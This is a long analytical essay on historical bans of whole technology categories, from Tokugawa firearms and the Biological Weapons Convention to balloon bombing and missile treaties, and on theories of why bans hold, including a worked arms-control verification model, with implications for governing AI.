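# Bans on whole categories of technology: why they held or failed, and what they suggest for AI

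## What a ban on a whole technology is, and how to tell whether it held

A category ban forbids a whole kind of technology, or all use of it, with no exemption for meeting a safety standard or getting a licence. Most law on dangerous technology is milder. Safety regulation lets people build and use a technology if it meets a standard, such as the requirement that cars have working brakes. Licensing lets only approved people have it, as with explosives for quarrying.

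People arguing over whether governments could forbid particular kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite five examples: guns in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868; biological weapons; lasers built to blind; human cloning; and heritable editing, which means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that descendants inherit the change. Scholars disagree about which of these bans held, partly because they use "ban" and "held" in different senses.

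A technology can also go unused without any ban. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, uses the wider term "technological restraint" for any decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned over cost and worries about risk, and OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet that a committee cancelled. Unlike restraint of this kind, a ban requires a rule, so someone has to state what it forbids.

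### What a ban can cover

A ban can apply at any stage of a technology's life: research, production, ownership, sale or use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and retaining the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already made it illegal to use them in war. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it does not prevent anyone from developing or stockpiling them.

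The most ambitious bans target research itself. In 2019, prominent gene-editing scientists proposed a halt to heritable editing that, according to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, would have covered implanting an edited embryo but not laboratory research. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would forbid some research outright, including work on more efficient AI chips. The reasoning is that better methods can make AI more capable even without more computing power for training. The paper concedes that such a rule is hard to apply when private companies already hold much of the know-how.

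To judge whether a ban held, we need to know what it covers. An army laboratory can keep a prototype blinding laser without breaking any rule, but not anthrax grown for a weapon.

A moratorium is a ban meant to last for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The 2019 proposal on heritable gene editing, reproduced by UNAM Global, did "not mean a permanent ban". It called for a fixed period with no clinical use at all, and *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2019) gives the suggested length as five years. After that, *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports, a country could go ahead only if it gave public notice, joined an open international assessment and made sure that its population broadly agreed.

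Moratoriums have a long history of lapsing. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907, France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aviation and opposed an extension, and too few states ratified one for it to matter. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that a fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare to race once it does. A ban with no end date, however, may outlast the danger. Even so, treaties rarely include conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke found no such conditions in a group of arms-control and environmental agreements that included the Biological Weapons Convention. The agreements mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

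An advance (or "ex ante") ban comes before the technology exists or is widely used. The laser protocol is an example, but the Tokugawa restrictions are not, because Japanese armies had already fought with guns for decades. An advance ban doesn't have to disarm owners or close factories. But nobody has seen the harm yet, so campaigners have to argue from analogy, and drafters have to guess what the finished technology will look like.

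Three more terms describe the practical difficulties of a ban, and air travel illustrates each. A technology is *dual use* if it has both harmless and harmful uses, as scissors can trim a thread or threaten a passenger. For the technologies at issue here, the two uses are usually peaceful and military. A *boundary* is the wording that separates what a ban forbids from what it allows, such as the limit of 100 millilitres on each container of liquid in hand luggage. That limit is meant to keep out explosives, and a guard can check it in a second by reading the label, but it also excludes a lot of harmless shampoo. *Verification* is the means by which parties check that others comply, as a smoke detector in an aircraft lavatory does for the ban on smoking. Dual use makes it harder both to draw a boundary and to verify compliance. A laboratory that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks a lot like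 one that grows them for a weapon, so the boundary has to depend on the laboratory's purpose, which no detector can measure.

### Three tests of success

The most obvious test of a ban is whether the forbidden thing appeared. Even this can be hard to establish, because violators hide what they do. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) cites evidence that the Soviet Union falsified its catch data for years to appear to comply with international whaling quotas.

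A single breach does not show that a ban failed. Raustiala distinguishes compliance, meaning only that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, meaning that the rule changed behaviour in the desired direction. Most drivers break the speed limit, yet speed limits seem to slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months. Similarly, a ban may have stopped fifty laboratories even if one broke it.

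The second test is whether the thing would have appeared without the ban. Most of the scholarly disagreement is about this counterfactual problem. Suppose a lakeside town bans private hovercraft in 1990, and thirty years later nobody has ever seen one on the water. The ban passes the first test. But the district has four other lakes with no such rule, and nobody keeps a hovercraft on those either, because a hovercraft costs as much as a small house and the reeds tear its skirt. The ban fails the second test because nobody was going to keep a hovercraft on the town's lake anyway. If hovercraft had become common on the other four lakes, their absence from the town's lake would have been good evidence that the ban worked.

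For most of their history, Raustiala writes, the whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the effect on whaling was close to nil. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this is normal for international agreements, because states tend to choose treaties they can comply with. Other scholars had taken the good record of compliance as a sign that enforcement hardly matters. The paper compares this to deciding that rehearsals are useless because a school orchestra lost three quarters of them and still made few mistakes in concert, without checking whether it had switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

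Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A mutual cut of 5% survives if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers come from one stylised model of trade, but the point also applies to bans. Good compliance with undemanding bans is weak evidence that states would comply with a ban on something they badly want.

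One way to estimate what would have happened without a ban is a natural experiment, such as the four other lakes, in which most conditions stay the same and one or two change. Natural experiments are rare, and a ban that covers most of the world leaves few places without it to compare. The alternative is what Raustiala calls counterfactual analysis, which compares the actual outcome with the analyst's best guess about events without the rule. For tariffs or pollution, Downs and colleagues suggest basing the guess on the level at the time of signing or on the trend before it. Neither works well for an advance ban, because the level is zero and there is no trend.

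For a new technology, it makes more sense to look for signs that someone was tempted by it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. Old budgets, prototypes and sales brochures can show such temptation. Without them, people tend to guess according to their general outlook. Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, holds that people adopt new technologies by default and reject very few, which would make any lasting absence remarkable. Maas warns that hindsight can make an absence seem unremarkable. When a state gives up a promising technology over risk or moral concern, people looking back tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced ahead had it seen a chance. Both are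 reasons to require evidence in each case before concluding that nobody wanted the technology.

The third test is whether the boundary stayed where the drafters put it. In the lake example, residents might switch to airboats, flat-hulled boats with a large fan at the stern, which are as loud as hovercraft but not covered by the rule. In 1868 a group of European states renounced small explosive projectiles. In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded inside the body without exploding and left comparable wounds. The Hague conference of 1899 prohibited expanding bullets as well, and Britain accepted that prohibition by 1907. The original wording was too narrow, but states cared enough about the ban to extend it, which counts in its favour. Boundaries can also shrink as exceptions accumulate or governments read a key word more narrowly, and a ban can then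 remain in force while prohibiting very little.

### The five cases

The Tokugawa case fits the definition of a category ban least well. Maas lists it as a 250-year firearms ban imposed from above, but the shogunate never rid the country of guns. It worked largely by controlling who could make them, which is close to licensing.

The two treaties specify what they forbid more clearly than who would stop a violator. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects another can consult it or, according to a United Nations (2025) paper, ask the Security Council to investigate. Diplomats were still negotiating over verification in August 2026, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Nearly every state has still joined the convention. SIPRI counts 190 members, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*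 (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* has 109 parties, according to its treaty record, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it provides for no inspections or sanctions.

Cloning and embryo editing have no worldwide treaty of this kind. Most countries, including Germany, France and Canada, ban reproductive cloning in their own laws, according to THECIS (2025). In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that making genetically modified children would be irresponsible until scientists knew it was safe. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, pictured in *Top Scientists Call for Moratorium Blocking Gene-Edited Babies; Critics Want Action* (Funk, 2019), presented work at a meeting in Hong Kong that had produced such children.

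| Case | Date | What the ban forbids | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | 1600s to mid-1800s | Making guns without official permission | Gunsmiths and other subjects of the shogun | The shogunate | Guns largely left warfare, though many stayed in private hands |
| Biological weapons | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, making, acquiring and keeping them | 189 or 190 states | No inspectors; states can go to the Security Council | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale; no state openly keeps such weapons |
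| Blinding lasers | Adopted 1995, in force 1998 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 states at the UN's count | Nobody beyond the states themselves | No confirmed use in battle |
| Human cloning | Late 1990s onward | Creating a cloned child | Scientists and clinics, country by country | National authorities | No confirmed birth |
| Edited human embryos | 2015 onward | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Scientists, by professional agreement and some national laws | Colleagues, funders and national authorities | Broken in 2018; a Chinese court jailed the scientist |

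Most of the bans in the table do fairly well on the first test, and scholars can explain each of those results in at least two ways. They draw on four competing explanations. The low-demand explanation is that a ban lasts only where few people wanted the technology in the first place. The detection explanation is that parties keep a ban when each can tell whether the others are cheating, because a violator gains less from a violation that others will probably discover. The stigma explanation is that shared condemnation can deter parties from using a technology, however useful it is. The bottleneck explanation is that few people or firms hold some material, skill or facility that the technology needs, so a government can enforce the ban by watching only them.

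## The view that only unwanted technologies stay banned

The low-demand explanation comes from soldiers and lawyers who watched governments try to ban weapons and mostly fail. At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, delegates discussed a ban on shells that spread poison gas. Alfred Mahan, a naval captain and strategist on the American delegation, would not support it. He argued that people had always called new weapons barbarous, and that the weapons had "nevertheless eventually been adopted". Nobody had built a gas shell yet, so nobody could show that it would be needlessly cruel. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936) still counted Mahan among "a few practical delegates" who remembered that earlier protests had done nothing to stop the musket. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War, though states later banned it.

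Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, turned the idea into a general rule: conferences restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". A government can limit something useful to one citizen, such as how much land a person may own, because it has authority over all the citizens whose interests conflict. No one has that authority over states, so Royse concluded that a conference can adopt only rules of war that every important army can accept. The Red Cross rules passed because they served every army's interests. The ban on poison passed partly because poison endangered the army that used it. Royse allowed for one outside check, public opinion, which rules out acts such as killing prisoners, but thought that wartime propaganda could weaken this check considerably.

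The foreword to the same book makes a slightly different claim, that no power in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The difference matters because a state may willingly ban an effective weapon that only its rivals have.

### What makes a weapon easy or hard to ban

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) surveys weapons from poison to the atomic bomb and identifies six properties that seem to affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon.

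| Property | When limits are easier to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon adds little | Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in fortifications. Despite long campaigns against them, they remain lawful against troops |
| Novelty | No clear pattern | States accepted early limits on bombing from the air, but resisted them for submarines and, at first, for blinding lasers |
| Deployment | Few armies have the weapon | Few states had biological weapons in any number when a treaty banned their use in 1925 |
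| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals struggle to treat the wounds | Glass fragments do not show up on X-rays, so surgeons have to search for them. A 1980 protocol bans weapons that injure mainly in this way |
| Disruptiveness | The weapon leaves the military order as it is | Submarines threatened Britain's command of the sea, and repeated attempts to ban them failed |
| Notoriety | The public finds the weapon repellent | Campaigners turned opinion against landmines, although armies had laid hundreds of millions of them |

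Watts thinks effectiveness may matter most, and separates two kinds. One is access, the ability to reach an enemy who used to be out of reach, as aircraft and submarines could. The other is the ability to win a war outright, as the atomic bomb seemed to do in 1945. In decades of talks on the laws of war, the nuclear powers refused any specific limit on its use.

Deployment and disruptiveness follow demand fairly closely. Armies buy large numbers of weapons that work, and a weapon that doesn't work is unlikely to upset the military order. But medical compatibility and notoriety are less tied to demand. A public campaign against landmines doesn't make them any worse at stopping an advancing column, yet most states have joined a treaty against mines aimed at people. Public disgust seems to have moved many of these governments, but the United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily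 in mines and had the most to give up, resisted the treaty.

The list is more useful for organising the history than for predicting it. Watts drew the six properties from the same cases they are supposed to explain, and offers no way to weigh one against another. Poison ought to have been hard to ban, because it could upset a whole political order by killing a king, yet societies have condemned it since antiquity. Watts suggests that poison disrupted politics more than battles. That may be right, but it adjusts the explanation to fit a known result. Watts also accepts that politics, religion, timing and even personalities can outweigh anything about the weapon itself.

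### Crossbows, submarines and balloons

The usual story about the crossbow fits Royse's view well. Many historians report that in 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of bishops under Pope Innocent II, forbade its use against Christians on pain of a solemn curse. Crossbows alarmed knights because a bolt could by then pierce the best armour, and a conscript with little training could shoot one. The condemnation had little visible effect. By the fourteenth century some cities required their citizens to own a crossbow, and nobles gave them to one another as diplomatic gifts. Crossbows left the battlefield only when guns replaced them.

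The crossbow case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The council's text mentions slingers and archers, and one commentary that Watts cites takes it to be about betting on archery at tournaments. Watts does not claim to know which reading is right. Even if the council meant to ban the weapon, it could threaten spiritual punishment but had no way to take crossbows from armies. The ban may have failed because demand was strong or because enforcement was weak, and we can't tell from this case which mattered.

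Submarines are a better test, because states negotiated detailed rules and then fought a war. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed that no submarine should sink a merchant ship without first stopping it, searching it and putting everyone aboard in safety. The public seemed to agree with Root. The American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for restraints on submarines, and 4,000 supporting their free use. But a submarine that surfaces to search a ship gives up its main protection and has no room for dozens of rescued sailors. The treaty containing Root's rule never came into force.

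At the 1930 naval conference, Britain asked for a complete ban on submarines. Japan and others opposed it, and the conference returned to Root's rules. A 1936 agreement repeated the duty to rescue the crew before sinking a merchant ship. More states ratified this agreement, but no major naval power kept to it in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but did not punish him for it.

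W. Hays Parks, an American expert on the law of war whose account Watts follows, thinks the submarine may have been too effective to regulate. He also sees the rules as a disguised attempt to make submarines useless after the attempt to abolish them failed. Britain had a large surface fleet and so a lot to lose from submarines.

A century earlier Britain had paid for underwater weapons itself. In an introduction to Royse's book, the US Navy captain J. O. Fisher describes how William Pitt's government hired the American inventor Robert Fulton in 1804 to attack enemy fleets with submarine bombs. On 15 October 1805 Fulton blew up a brig while Pitt watched. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and Fulton got no more money. Earl St Vincent, an admiral, had already called Pitt a fool for encouraging a kind of war that those who commanded the seas "did not want".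 Fulton's bombs worked as well as before, but after Trafalgar Britain had less need of them and more to lose if other countries copied them.

The clearest case for the low-demand view is the lapsed balloon ban of 1899, because many of the same states considered much the same rule twice, eight years apart. The 1899 conference refused to limit artillery, rifles or explosives, but it accepted the balloon ban in full session without debate. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind. When the Austrians floated bombs towards Venice in 1849, the wind, by most accounts, carried them back over the Austrian lines. Royse found no record of anyone even experimenting with balloon bombing in the last decades before the conference.

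Russia wanted the ban to be permanent. The American military delegate, Captain William Crozier, asked for five years instead, because someone might invent a practical way to use balloons. Royse suspects that Crozier was also thinking of aeroplanes. In 1896 a steam-driven model built by the American scientist Samuel Langley had flown three quarters of a mile, and by 1899 the US government had given Langley $50,000 to build one that could carry a man. Crozier told the delegates that where the conference had declined to limit a weapon, it had meant to protect the weapon's effectiveness, even at the risk of more suffering.

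By 1907 airships could be steered, and Watts lists Russia, which had asked for a permanent ban in 1899, among the states that did not ratify the temporary renewal. The improvement in aircraft is by far the most likely reason for the change, since governments were no worse at detecting airships than in 1899 and there is little sign that they had become more tolerant of cruelty.

States agreed in 1907 not to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means", wording meant to cover attacks from the air, but that rule restricts a use of the technology rather than the technology itself. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in November 1911, in a war between Italy and Turkey. The renewed balloon ban may still formally be in force, because it was to last until a third Hague conference, which never met. It did not apply in either world war because it covered only wars in which every belligerent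 had joined it. Some scholars think that even failed bans like this one make later bans easier to establish.

### Useful weapons that states did ban

Russia led the effort to ban explosive bullets after developing ones that worked, which makes it hard to accept Royse's view that they were among the inefficient weapons states could easily spare. Russian engineers developed the bullets in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons, and armies also used them to find the range in mountains. By 1867 the Russians had a version that exploded on hitting a human body. Russia then called the conference at St Petersburg where, in 1868, states renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Nineteen states joined, including many of the major military powers.

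Russia's motives may not have been purely humanitarian. Some writers think it feared an arms race it could not afford, and others think it worried about what the bullets would do to its own troops. Both accounts still count against the low-demand view, since in each Russia wanted to get rid of the bullet because it worked.

Later history supports Royse's view better. Airmen in the First World War found explosive bullets very useful, and draft rules of 1923 allowed them in air combat. Royse treats this as making the bullets legal again, although no government ever adopted the rules. Armies later bought exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds, which weigh far less than the 400-gram limit, for use against light vehicles, and argued that the ban did not cover bullets designed to destroy equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that customary law still forbids shooting people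 with exploding bullets. The United States rejected even that, and seems to accept a ban only on bullets designed to explode inside the body. Watts reports that many experts now regard the 1868 rule as obsolete. The ban has lasted best for use against people, which armies needed least because an ordinary bullet will usually put a soldier out of action.

Something similar happened with expanding bullets. At The Hague in 1899, Britain insisted it needed them for colonial wars, and the United States sided with Britain. Most of the other delegations accepted the argument that the bullets made wounds needlessly severe. They probably also saw an advantage in depriving Britain of a bullet it considered essential while giving up little themselves. Parks describes the declaration as an arms control agreement, which is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

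Like the balloon ban, the declaration covered only wars in which every belligerent had joined the declaration, so Britain could still use the bullet in colonial campaigns, the use it valued most. Watts thinks this probably explains why Britain accepted the declaration in 1907. Britain gave up the bullet for wars between the major powers, where it had not claimed any great need for it.

The bullet also shows how the low-demand explanation can become circular. Royse called it "non-effective", while Britain, which issued it to soldiers, called it essential. If we take the ban itself as evidence that nobody wanted the weapon, no case could count against the explanation. Britain's protests in 1899 are better evidence of demand, because they came before the ban.

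Britain also changed its position on bombing. It had not signed the balloon declaration of 1899, but it ratified the 1907 renewal, just as airships were becoming useful. It probably did so out of fear, because the Royal Navy protected Britain from invasion but an airship could fly over the fleet. Royse points out that London had been safe from bombardment only because no cannon on the Continent could reach it.

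Britain liked the ban more as airships improved, the opposite of what we would expect if Royse's inverse proportion held for each state separately. A more effective weapon is more valuable to own, but it is also more important to keep from others. Which matters more depends on the state's position. In 1856 Britain and France condemned privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade, as barbarous. The United States refused to give it up because it relied on privateers to make up for its small navy.

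Royse's narrower claim fits these cases fairly well. Britain had no lead in airships to give up, and it kept its expanding bullets for the wars in which it wanted them. Russia is the hardest case because it had the explosive bullet, although it may have expected to lose a race to build more. But the narrower claim also allows for many more bans than the inverse proportion does. States could agree to ban a very effective weapon if each feared the weapon more than it wanted it and could trust the others to comply.

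### Technologies that people passed up

The evidence goes beyond weapons treaties. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and says many need much more investigation. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives some examples. Governments abandoned most of the roughly 30 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In England, investors left mechanised sawmills unbuilt for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that account is right, this mistaken belief held back a machine that people would have used.

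Other items in the collection look less impressive. The physicist Edward Teller drew up plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it had no obvious military use. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the collection, objected that many of the technologies may have lost for ordinary technical, economic or military reasons. The objection focused on the electric car. In the early 1900s electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, and Maas attributes their decline partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks weak batteries are a far better explanation. Batteries stored about five times as much energy for their size or weight in 2020 as in 1990, which suggests how weak earlier ones were, and nobody has measured an effect of masculinity that is nearly as large.

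Another commenter replied that culture and technology are hard to separate here, because a more fashionable electric car would have attracted more investment, and its batteries might have improved sooner. That is possible, but of the cars drivers could buy in 1910, the electric ones were worse for long journeys. The wider objection stands too. Maas accepts that the people who cancelled a project often did think it unworkable or too expensive, and finds only a few cases that seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. The 160 cases are therefore worth investigating, but we can't assume they are all examples of successful restraint.

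AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* addresses the objection more directly by estimating what each technology would have been worth. It has investigated only three cases so far. Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter global warming, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that turned away from it. The third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that using them during the COVID-19 pandemic would have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

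Each of these ranges spans a factor of ten, but even the low ends are large, so it would be hard to dismiss all three as poor technologies. However, they are not clear examples of bans. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that geoengineering is not explicitly illegal, but that opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even research on it. US regulators never outlawed nuclear power, but they added requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense.

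A defender of Royse could also argue that the people who made these decisions had little to gain from the technology. Challenge trials may be worth trillions of dollars to the public, but an ethics board that approves one will take the blame if a volunteer dies, and nobody will thank it for the patients who survive because a vaccine came early. An official who licenses a nuclear plant is in much the same position. These cases are good evidence that a society can pass up something very valuable when the people who decide don't share in the gain. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because a government that gives up a useful weapon may itself lose the next war.

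## The view that bans hold where cheating can be detected

Even a government that would be happy to give up a weapon wants to know whether its rivals have done the same. On this view, a ban can hold even when demand for the weapon is strong, but governments that badly want it must be monitored more closely.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and two rivals that both cut back could keep the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting its rival inspect. They therefore ask why states so often refuse inspectors, even when they have no forbidden weapons to hide.

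### A deal without inspections

In their model, two countries divide something both want, such as the income from a river on their border, worth 1 each year. Country B could build a new weapon in secret, and country A watches for it. Each year A either offers B a share of the income or takes a costly step against B, such as going to war or building weapons of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to spend money on the weapon that year. If the work succeeds, B reveals the weapon at once and demands a larger share. If it fails, A may notice the attempt.

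Without a deal, B tries to arm and A may fight to prevent it, and either way the two countries waste money. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A gives it a larger share of the income in return. A takes back the extra share if it catches B cheating. With no inspectors in B's territory, such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
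|---|---|---|
| δ | How much next year's income counts compared with this year's | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one year's work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a year's work that has not produced the weapon | Varies |
| k | Cost to B of one year's work | 0.05 |
| S | What the deal saves: all future income, minus what A and B would each get without a deal | 2 |
| W | What B can expect in total once it has the weapon | 8.5 |
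| V | What B can expect in total if the deal collapses before it has the weapon | 2 |

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. If A would have 6 and B would have 2 after the deal collapsed, the deal saves the 2 that would otherwise be lost.

The formula compares two plans for B. If B complies, and A hands over everything the deal saves, B can expect V + S from next year. If B cheats, it pays k now. With probability λ it gets the weapon, worth W. Otherwise it gets V if A catches it and V + S if A does not. Subtracting one plan from the other puts the reward B risks losing on the left of the formula and its temptation to cheat on the right.

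In the example, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6.5 − 0.05, or 0.535. If A has a 10% chance of detecting each year's work, the left side is 0.9 × 0.19 × 2, or 0.342, and B cheats. At 30%, it is 0.9 × 0.37 × 2, or 0.666, and the deal holds. The deal holds above about 22%, even though A could then miss the work in most years. The weapon takes ten years on average, so with a 22% chance each year, A would catch B before the weapon is finished about two times in three.

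Weapons that take less time to build need closer monitoring. If each year's work had a 20% chance of success and nothing else changed, the tipping point would rise to about 53%. A complete ban can also be harder to police than a limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a ban, because a few secret warheads matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any.

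### How inspections can sink a deal

If A's spying falls short of the tipping point, B can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the inspectors could learn only whether B was building the weapon, the two countries could always find a deal, however tempted B was. With good enough monitoring, A would discover cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by trying one.

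Real inspectors also notice other things, such as where B keeps its aircraft. Suppose that inspections raise the chance of detection to 90% but also teach A enough to raise its expected value of war from 6 to 7.5. If B's value stays at 2, the deal now saves only 0.5. The left side of the formula falls to 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.5, or 0.41, which is below B's temptation of 0.535. Even certain detection would raise it only to 0.45. A would probably catch B cheating, but it expects to do so well in a war that it has little reason to reward B for keeping the peace. If the inspections had raised A's value only to 6.5, the left side would be 1.23 and the deal would hold.

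A deal with inspections must also be worth more to B than expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and worth more to A than attacking while its information is fresh. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter B from cheating without tempting A to attack, and sometimes no level of access does both. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two countries that can both arm. The savings from the deal then have to outweigh the temptations to arm and to attack at once.

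Negotiators can sometimes reduce the risk that inspections will expose military secrets by changing what they ban. Inspectors can check a ban on making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium by visiting a few large plants, whereas checking a ban on building bombs from it might require searching many military bases. A neutral inspectorate that reported only "complying" or "cheating" would keep each country's secrets from the other, but both countries would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out.

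### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq distrusted its inspectors, with some reason. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and parts of its biological programme became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

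To settle the matter, inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

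Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not put the regime at risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any of them and there would have been no war. That seems too strong, because the government meant to rearm later. They have better evidence for the narrower claim that fear of inspections drove Iraq's behaviour. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

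Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one without inspections. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspectors might have checked them, but Britain did not want inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen, in the Admiralty's words, "to a dangerously low level", and ministers feared that if France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise of help against Germany.

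Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies would then not have needed to tell military lorries from civilian ones. But the ban would also have deprived the economy of every lorry and bus, which is probably why the idea appears only in a footnote.

A 1951 CIA report warned that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1964, a proposed freeze on missiles failed because the Soviet Union refused inspections. In 1972, the two sides agreed to limit missile launchers in SALT I, a treaty that relied on each side's own surveillance. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union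 launched both from similar pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in underground silos. The two changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but on either account SALT I became possible once each side could check the other from a distance.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is closer to a category ban, since it abolished a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either. A later American proposal limited intrusive inspections to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of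 the permitted ones. The treaty's inspections ended after a set period. Vaynman and Volpe report that American intelligence detected a Russian violation in 2014. The risk of detection had not deterred Russia from cheating, but detection let the United States respond, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Which technologies are hardest to watch

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether features of a technology can predict these problems. The first feature is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it from civilian to military use. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship. Factory equipment is harder to judge. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to tell general-purpose machines from those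 meant for making arms, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

The second feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and by the cost of each extra unit, because cheaper technologies spread more widely. Integration affects what else an inspector will see. Someone checking a drone factory for armed models may learn how the country makes its other drones, while an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the country's tanks.

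The study rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Each received a high or low score for distinguishability and separate scores for military and civilian integration. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Telling military from civilian use | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, spacecraft before 1970 | In both episodes |
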